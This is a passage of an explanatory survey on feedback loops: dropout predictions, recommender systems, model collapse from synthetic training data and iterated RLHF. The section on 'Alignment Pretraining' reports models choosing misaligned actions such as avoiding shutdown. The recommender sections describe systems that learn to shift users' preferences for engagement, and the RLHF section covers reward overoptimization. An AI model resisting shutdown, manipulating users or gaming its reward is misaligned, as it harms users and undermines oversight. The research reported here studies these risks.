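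Prices could have moved the same way for other reasons. During the 1970s and 1980s, trading became cheaper and borrowing shares to sell became easier, so the market came closer to the formula's assumptions. Competing traders might have found roughly the same prices without the formula, because anyone who noticed a mispriced option could make money. And after seeing American share prices fall by more than a fifth in a day, traders had good reason to pay more for protection, whatever had caused the fall. The printed sheets prove that traders used the formula, but price records cannot show what options would have cost if nobody had published it.

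### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A model can be accurate and widely used without having much effect on the outcome it predicts. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. The state gives the predictions to schools, which decide whom to help and how. If the help works, more of the high-risk students should graduate on time than the system predicted.

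Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used almost a decade of the system's records to look for such an effect. The predictions sorted students accurately by their risk of dropping out. We can infer little from this alone about the system's influence, because the sorting could be accurate if the warnings changed nothing, or if extra help raised many students' chances of graduating but left their order much the same.

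The labels allowed a better test, because two students with almost equal predicted chances of graduating can get different labels if a cutoff falls between them. Such students should be similar in other ways, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence that the label affected graduation. The researchers estimated that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

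Schools may have ignored the labels, already known which students were struggling, or offered help that didn't work. They may also have helped students on both sides of the cutoff, in which case the system could have had a benefit that wouldn't show up in this comparison. Distinguishing these explanations requires information on what each school did for each student, in addition to records of predictions and graduations.

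The researchers also question whether schools need individual predictions. In Wisconsin, a student's chance of graduating depends heavily on their school and district. The researchers argue that the state could use information about those environments to choose which schools and districts to help, and that this would target help about as efficiently as individual predictions, even if the predictions are highly accurate and the help is effective.

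## Recommender systems: where simulations and platform studies disagree

A recommender system acts on its own predictions, whereas a dropout warning can affect a student only if a school acts on it. The system chooses which posts, videos or songs a person sees, then learns from how the person responds. Companies usually train these systems to increase engagement, such as clicks or watch time.

A recommender can get more engagement by finding what a user already likes, or by shifting the user's tastes toward things that are easier to supply or predict. This change in tastes is a preference shift, and a system that gains from it is steering its users.

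Suppose a news app shows one story per visit. A reader has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a science story and, at first, a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a celebrity story. Each celebrity story the app shows raises the chance of a click on the next one by 5 percentage points. An app that maximizes the chance of the next click always shows science and gets an average of 5 clicks in ten visits. An app that plans ten visits ahead always shows celebrity stories and averages 6.25 clicks, and the reader ends up preferring them. The two strategies tie over five visits, so changing the reader's taste gains clicks only for an app that plans more than five visits ahead.

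### Simulated users

Rewarding a system only for the next click seems to remove its incentive to change users for the sake of later clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether systems trained this way stay short-sighted. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the system does not act on it.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent decides in each round whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only for the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with a basic training method the agents almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents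 often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned from immediate rewards, but the selection favored agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Q-learning, another common method, produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs without such selection.

This matters for recommenders because companies also select between systems. A company that tests several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks might favor a version that changes its users, even if each version is trained only to predict the next click.

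Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which kind of article each visitor would click and put that kind at the top. In the simulation, users always became more interested in the kind of article they saw at the top, and they visited more often the more they liked the top article. Across 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

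The rules of this simulation guaranteed that users' interests would change under any recommender, but the training method affected how much they changed. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, and it caused less when accuracy was low. The researchers tried to prevent the extra change by repeatedly moving each system to a different copy of the environment, so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

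Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a more detailed model of users. Each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer the two are. Users tend to choose the items they like best from those shown. They then adjust their preferences, partly towards what they expect the feed to keep offering. This idea is adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose more consistently, which makes them easier to satisfy.

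The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to maximize engagement over the whole interaction. The second system got 31 per cent more engagement, but it also moved almost all users from their starting preferences to one small region of the circle. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, though not as far, so removing the incentive to change users did not prevent the change.

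Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which changing users would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that real users may be more complicated. The simulation therefore supports the claim that if users' tastes shift toward what the feed shows them, and some tastes are easier to serve than others, a system that plans ahead can learn to exploit this.

### Bots on YouTube

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers towards extreme political videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tested this claim by having automated accounts replay 125 viewing histories selected from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 32 were centrist and 93 included far-right videos.

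For each real person's viewing history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three took their next 60 from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top video in the sidebar. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

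In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. In both cases, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right recommendations remained after 90 videos.

This is good evidence that YouTube's system in early 2023 was not pushing such viewers to further extremes. It is weaker evidence about preference shift, because a bot has no tastes to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the person's choices and the bot's to the person's own preference, but earlier YouTube recommendations may have helped form that preference. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the viewing of "borderline" content, so the results are not conclusive about earlier years.

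### Trials with real users

Researchers can detect changes in people only by studying people. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ordinary feeds with chronological ones, which showed the newest posts first. *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023) gives the sample as 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

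Two later trials were run on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move politically hostile posts up or down in people's feeds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. All three trials assigned people to feeds at random.

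| Trial | People and duration | Behavior | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: algorithm off | About 44,000, three months | About a fifth less time on the platform | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 people, one week | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 people, one week | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
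| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 1,206 people, seven weeks | More engagement, more conservative activists followed | More conservative on policy and current events |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 3,759 people, seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

(The degrees are on a scale from 0 to 100. Each group includes people who kept their original feed, for comparison.)

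In the Meta trial, the chronological feed increased political content on Facebook by 15 per cent and content from untrustworthy sources by 69 per cent, and reduced uncivil posts by 43 per cent, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. Yet people's views on issues, hostility to the other party and political knowledge did not change significantly. In a related experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes.

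The ordinary feed was changing during the Meta trial. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, some to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent. The trial therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm, and part of the difference in untrustworthy content may have been temporary. It is less clear whether the emergency changes also hid an effect on attitudes.

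Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A combined index of their attitudes to policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change, and switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

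The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the trial, conservative accounts' share of posts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants supplied feed data at that stage, so this figure is uncertain. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to, so removing it does not undo its earlier effects. As in the model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, the population's behaviour depends on past algorithms as well as the current one.

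Participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those who preferred the chronological feed may be easier to influence for some other reason. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

### Why the results differ

The simulations and the trials made different comparisons. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-horizon recommender with a long-horizon one. The trials compared a company's existing feed with a chronological or rearranged one, and none of them varied the recommender's horizon. In the Meta trial, the algorithm kept people on the platform for longer, but this could be because it matched their existing preferences, changed those preferences, or both.

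Guess and colleagues suggested that three months might be too short to change polarization, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Their participants had also used the ordinary feed beforehand, so if its effects last, as the X trial suggests, switching it off would be a poor way to detect them. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within a week, so study length cannot fully explain the disagreement. They cut people's exposure to one narrow kind of content by 91 per cent, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out. Other targeted changes also seem to work. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems, four of them designed to reduce polarization, in a trial with 9,386 people, and found statistically significant effects on polarization, positive experiences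 and time spent on the platform.

A trial that changes a few users' feeds leaves everyone else's unchanged. In the Meta trial, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic, and those friends may have shared whatever the algorithm showed them. Writers and politicians kept producing the kind of posts the algorithm rewards. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta trial. In that paper's own experiment, participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. They answered straight after each post, so the effect may not have lasted.

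Researchers can simulate a change to the whole network, but they have to assume how people respond. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated giving everyone a chronological feed. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but rose in about a third of the months studied. Simulated users could see only accounts they had already retweeted, so the model leaves out the new follows that seem to have mattered in the X trial.

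The trials also measured attitudes more than preferences. The two can change separately; someone can feel colder towards the other party without wanting to read more political posts. A change in users benefits a recommender only if it affects what they click or watch. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, people's feelings towards the other party changed, but their visits, likes, reposts and time on X did not change detectably. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. An engagement-trained system might promote politics in general, since political posts got more engagement than other posts, but there was no sign in this trial that it would benefit from making people more hostile. A small benefit could have gone undetected, and a week is a short time for one to appear.

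A company could measure preference shift directly by randomly assigning people to a short-sighted or a long-horizon recommender for several months, then offering both groups the same varied selection and comparing what they choose. The accounts people followed in the X trial come closest to such a measure, but people can follow only accounts they have come across, so they may follow a new account because they have just discovered it, not because their taste has changed.

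Without this kind of measurement, researchers have to guess the most important number in the simulations, which is how much each recommendation changes a reader's taste. If each celebrity story in the news app raised the reader's interest by half a percentage point instead of five, changing the reader's taste would take 41 visits to break even instead of 5. An app that planned ten visits ahead would then keep recommending science. Carroll and colleagues propose learning how tastes respond from records of what people were shown and what they chose. In their simulation, a model trained this way ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the long-horizon system had moved users from their original tastes. Nobody could check the model's estimates against the true preferences of real people.

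### Judging a system by preferences it has changed

Even a perfect measurement of preference shift would not show whether the shift was bad. A listener who learns to love jazz from a music service may be grateful for it, but it is unclear whether to judge the service by the listener's old tastes or the new ones.

Carroll and colleagues scored each simulated recommender by three sets of preferences. Higher scores are better.

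| Preferences used to judge the items chosen | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Ordinary engagement measures track how well a system satisfies the preferences users have at the time. This respects what people want now, but a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would score well as long as the new ones were easy to satisfy. Asking users afterwards whether they approve of the change has a similar weakness, since the system may have influenced their answer.

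Judging recommenders by users' **initial preferences** flags the long-horizon system, because users would originally have slightly disliked its items. This standard also counts every change in preference as a loss, including the jazz lover's. Training a recommender on it alone would favor keeping users' preferences as they were. In the table, the penalized system fits users' initial preferences better than the preferences they have while using it.

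**Natural preferences.** Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users' preferences with those the same users would have developed if they had known about all the available content and chosen freely from it. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the researchers use the preferences of users shown a random selection instead. But a random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever people happen to have produced. On a site full of celebrity gossip, it would make a growing taste for gossip look natural. In the simulation, a random feed also changed preferences, in roughly the opposite direction to the two engagement-trained recommenders.

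The penalized system in the table was trained on a combination of all three standards, weighted equally. Carroll and colleagues present this as a way of hedging between imperfect definitions of value. The result depends largely on the weights, and users' behavior doesn't show which weights are right. If preferences at the time have a weight of 1, the unpenalized long-horizon system beats the short-sighted one when the other two standards each have a weight below about 0.34, and loses to it above that.

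Krueger and colleagues would judge a recommender by how it gets its results rather than by where its users end up. They want it to have no incentive to change users' preferences. This is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them, since people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument. This standard avoids choosing between users' old and new tastes, but it permits harmful changes that happen by accident. The short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation had no reason to plan a change in its users, but it still moved their preferences far from where they started.

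## Training experiments: models that learn from text by or about earlier models

A recommender creates feedback through its users. A language model can influence later models more directly, because developers train new models on web text that includes the output of earlier ones. Mistakes and gaps in that output can then carry over to the new models. Text describing how AI systems behave might also teach a new model to behave that way.

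### A bell curve that learns from itself

A generative model produces new data resembling the data it learned from. One of the simplest is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher fits a Gaussian to n real measurements, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, fits a second Gaussian to those numbers, and keeps repeating the process.

If the samples were unlimited, every new curve would be identical to the last. Every Gaussian is therefore performatively stable in this setting, and nothing corrects an inaccurate curve towards the real measurements. With a finite sample, each fit is slightly wrong, and the next round starts from that fit.

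The usual estimate of the variance is right on average, so each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. In a typical run, the variance still shrinks over many rounds. For example, a rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. With n measurements, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per round on average, so the variance halves roughly every 70 rounds if n is 100, and every 700 if n is 1,000. The mean drifts randomly until the variance is so small that the mean hardly moves.

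An example with words shows how rare items, the tails of the distribution, are lost. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a text, and a model that has learned only word frequencies writes 1,000 words to train its successor. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it doesn't appear, the successor gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can get it back. Common words are much less likely to disappear in any one round, but over enough rounds all words but one are lost.

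Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that over an unlimited number of rounds both processes end this way with probability one if the sample size stays fixed. They distinguish early model collapse, when models begin to lose the tails, from late model collapse, when the output has little in common with the original data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, concluded that these simple models take a long time to collapse when the samples are large.

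### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model that Meta had trained on general text. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better.

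Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of this improvement. When the researchers included a random tenth of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

As the theory predicts, later models produced more text to which the first model gave a high probability. But they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

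This is an imperfect test of the theorem because the models did not sample fairly. They used beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so some variety would probably have disappeared even with unlimited generated datasets.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared fair and biased sampling in image models. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They measured the generated images' quality, their coverage of the variety in real images, and their overall distance from real images.

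When each model learned only from unbiased samples of earlier models' output, quality and variety both fell, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. The researchers then biased the sampling towards typical, better-looking images, much as people do when they post only their best results. This preserved quality, but variety disappeared faster. The overall distance from real images grew with both sampling methods.

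Keeping the original photographs in every training set only slowed the decline, but a supply of new real images could stop it. The models' quality then approached a level that depended on the mix of real and generated images but not on how good the first model was. In simulations with Gaussians, a moderate amount of generated data helped because it carried information from real data used in earlier rounds, but too much was harmful when the sampling was biased.

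### Keeping the old data

In most of these experiments, each round's generated data replaced the previous round's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. They trained each new model from scratch, either on the latest generated stories alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far.

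When new stories replaced old ones, the models' error on the original kind of story rose over the rounds. When stories accumulated, it stayed the same or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers trained control models on an equally large set of purely generated stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data here only means data from a fixed source. Stories for young children probably also have fewer rare words and facts to lose than the web does. In a separate test on photographs of faces, accumulation worked less well. The error kept rising slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

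Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference using linear regression. Suppose fitting a model to one batch of real data gives an average squared error of c, because the data are noisy. Each later batch consists of the current model's predictions plus fresh noise of the same size. If each new batch replaces the old data, its noise adds another c to the error, so the error after n rounds is cn.

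If the data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total. It agrees with the current model apart from its noise, so it moves the model by 1/n of what that noise would otherwise have caused. This adds c/n² to the squared error, and the total is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. In the control with ever larger sets of generated data, each round adds c/n, and that sum has no upper limit.

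| Rounds | Error if new data replace old | Same, with a growing amount of generated data | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.9c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.2c | 1.63c |
| No end | No limit | No limit | 1.64c |

These formulas give averages over many possible runs. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result to individual runs of linear regression. It shows that, with probability one, the error diverges if new data replace old data and does not diverge if the data accumulate.

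### What counts as collapse

Even with accumulation, the error in this model ends up 64 per cent higher than with real data alone. Whether that counts as model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some require only that error on real data increases, while others require it to increase without limit. Still others concern shrinking variance, the loss of rare data, or the appearance of output unlike anything in the original data.

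Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the distance between generated faces and real photographs doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that collapse had been avoided, since the images had stopped getting worse.

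Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited increase in error is unlikely in practice, because developers keep their old data and add to it. In the word-frequency example, the expected number of rounds before total collapse, when only one word remains, is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of the original variety. They calculate that, at the scale of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

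That calculation is reassuring only about the most extreme outcome, in which a model is reduced to one word. A model could lose many rare facts or minority dialects long before then. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the tails, though they cannot say how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and one of his co-authors had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment of those experiments is not independent.

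Other researchers are more pessimistic. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Dohmatob and colleagues, who argue that the degradation generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey, also warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Much of this is compatible with the accumulation result, because synthetic data can make a model permanently worse without making every generation worse than the last.

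The share of synthetic data may also matter less than its source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from each other. In this theory, a model collapses if any of its data come, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source of information. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data learned from stable sources.

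### A steady supply of real text

Hardt's theory of retraining treats real text as a stable signal. Let P* be the true probability of each next word in each context, and Pₜ the probabilities given by the model after t rounds. If a share λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new real text, the next model is

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

Subtracting P* from both sides gives Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*). Each round multiplies the error by λ, so after t rounds the error is λᵗ times its original size. If 90 per cent of the text is synthetic, 22 rounds reduce the error to about a tenth, since 0.9²² is 0.098. Suppose the first model gives a word a 5 per cent chance in some context where the true figure is 1 per cent. The next model gives it 4.6 per cent, and after 22 rounds the model gives it about 1.4 per cent.

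The share of real text can decline over time and the error will still go to zero, provided the shares from successive rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, so some of the error remains forever.

The correction is far slower if the developer keeps all past data. Newly generated text matches the current model, which already matches the whole pool, so adding it doesn't change the model. Only the new real text does, and each batch is a smaller fraction of the pool than the last. If 10 per cent of every round's additions are real, the error shrinks roughly as t⁻⁰·¹, where t is the number of rounds. Halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds, and reducing it to a tenth takes ten billion times as many. Errors in the music market's download charts shrink slowly for the same reason.

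Hardt's result is compatible with that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that keeping all the data was the remedy. Keeping it helped because their first dataset was good. The first dataset in Hardt's calculation is wrong, so keeping it preserves the mistake.

Hardt's calculation also assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the sampling noise that drives collapse. If all the text is synthetic, λ is 1 and his model never changes, whereas the Gaussian's variance shrinks to zero.

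A rough calculation for the frequency of one word can include both effects. Each round multiplies the existing error by λ and adds a new sampling error with variance s, which stays nearly constant if the frequency changes little. The variance of the total error, v, settles where v = λ²v + s, so

v = s/(1 − λ²).

When 90 per cent of the text is synthetic, v is about 5.3s. The frequency is noisier than with entirely real text, where v is s, but the noise no longer builds up without limit. A rare word that drops out can also return with the next batch of real text. If the developer threw away the synthetic text and used only the real tenth, the variance would be 10s, so including the synthetic text reduces the variance. This agrees with Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations of fair sampling.

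The calculation assumes that the synthetic text is a fair sample of what the model would write. This assumption fails when people post only the answers they like, or when the text is generated with methods such as beam search. A good test would vary the share of real text while keeping the total amount of training text constant. *SIGMA* (2026) uses this kind of design for language models. In one version, every round restarts from the same base model, which separates the effect of changing the data from the effect of training one model repeatedly.

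### Text about AI as a forecast

Training data also contain a lot of text about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A language model learns to predict text, so a model told that it is an AI assistant may act like the AIs described in its training data. If those AIs usually seek power or resist being switched off, the model may too, which would make the descriptions self-fulfilling.

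In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. All four learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which differed mainly in their content about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's training text and badly in the other's.

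The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions. The misaligned action went against what the AI's developers or users would want but had an obvious advantage for the AI, such as avoiding shutdown. Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The researchers used these to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

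| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Each question had only two options, so a model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time. The model with added bad behavior made that choice 51 per cent of the time on the article questions, which is weak evidence of any preference for misaligned actions.

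The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed neutral and favorable discussion as well as stories about dangerous AI, so it is unclear which kind of text was responsible. The researchers replaced the removed text with repeated documents, which may also have affected the result.

### Whether the effect survives later training

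Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then asked the article questions again, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read the good examples.

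After the additional training, the model that had read the bad examples did better than the one that had read ordinary text, so the bad examples were, if anything, self-defeating. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behavior early may be easier to train out of it. The timing seems to matter, though, because some models that read the bad examples only near the end of their initial training remained worse after the additional training.

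The good examples also worked when they were introduced late in training. A model that read them throughout its initial training later chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time without the special instruction, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that read them only in the last 1 per cent of that training. The method can therefore be tried on an existing model with little extra training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

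Tice and colleagues point out several limitations. They could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and their additional training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by AI, so more relevant training might have reduced the gap between the models. The models were tested on choosing answers to short questions, which is different from acting over many steps. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of unsafe data starts to behave badly in general.

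The experiment tested one direction of the loop, from descriptions of AI to a model's behavior. For the loop to close, the model's behavior would have to change what people write about AI, and a developer would have to train another model on the result. Even if new models behaved well and people wrote about them accurately, this could be slow, because decades of stories about dangerous AI would stay in the training data, like the early mistakes in Hardt's growing pool. Developers could speed it up by filtering out those stories or adding better examples.

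## Training experiments: reward models refitted to the policies they shaped

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF uses a limited number of judgements to build a reward model that can score any answer. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score well.

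### One round, and then another

1. The developer trains a language model to imitate good example answers. This is the starting policy.
2. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one.
3. The developer fits a reward model r to these choices. It puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Fitting makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.
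4. The policy writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

The penalty is there because the raters judged only the starting policy's answers. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like the ones the raters judged, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. In repeated RLHF, the developer therefore goes back to step 2 with the new policy, collects comparisons of its answers, refits the reward model and trains the policy again.

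In performative prediction terms, the reward model is the deployed model, and D(θ) is the set of comparisons that results from training a policy against it. The policy's answers always change, because training is meant to change them. Raters may also change their standards as they get used to a style, and users may change what they ask for and approve of. If only the answers change, this is covariate shift, and new comparisons supply the missing data. A change in the judgements is concept shift, and the refitted reward model learns the new standard whether or not it is better.

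### A reward model that never changes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied training without refitting the reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford enough human judgements, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked the policies with the gold model.

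The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is called overoptimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. After reinforcement learning, the gold score was roughly

R = d(α − β log d),

where α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than guess.

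Gao and colleagues used this formula to predict the effect of refitting. If the policy covers the same distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gold score with a single reward model peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10 and falls back to zero when d is about 28. Covering that longer distance in two rounds gives a score of 5.8, four rounds give 11.7, and eight give 17.5. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expected the prediction to fail if the rounds became too short.

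### Four rounds of refitting

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the repeated process for four rounds and varied three parts of it. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied new judgements on 1,000 instructions in each round.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
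|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for fitting | The latest, all so far, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All so far worked best |
| Reward model used for training | The latest, or a combination of all so far | Combining helped mainly with the larger reward models |
| Where the policy starts | The original policy, the latest one, or a blend | The original was the most reliable |

With the best choices, the reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores in each round, and the policy improved. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every choice tested. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains, but it assumes that the distances accumulate across rounds, and they did not in the best version because it restarted the policy each round.

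By the last round, the pooled set also had four times as many comparisons as the latest round. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total constant by sampling from every round, the results were only slightly better than with the latest comparisons alone. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more data.

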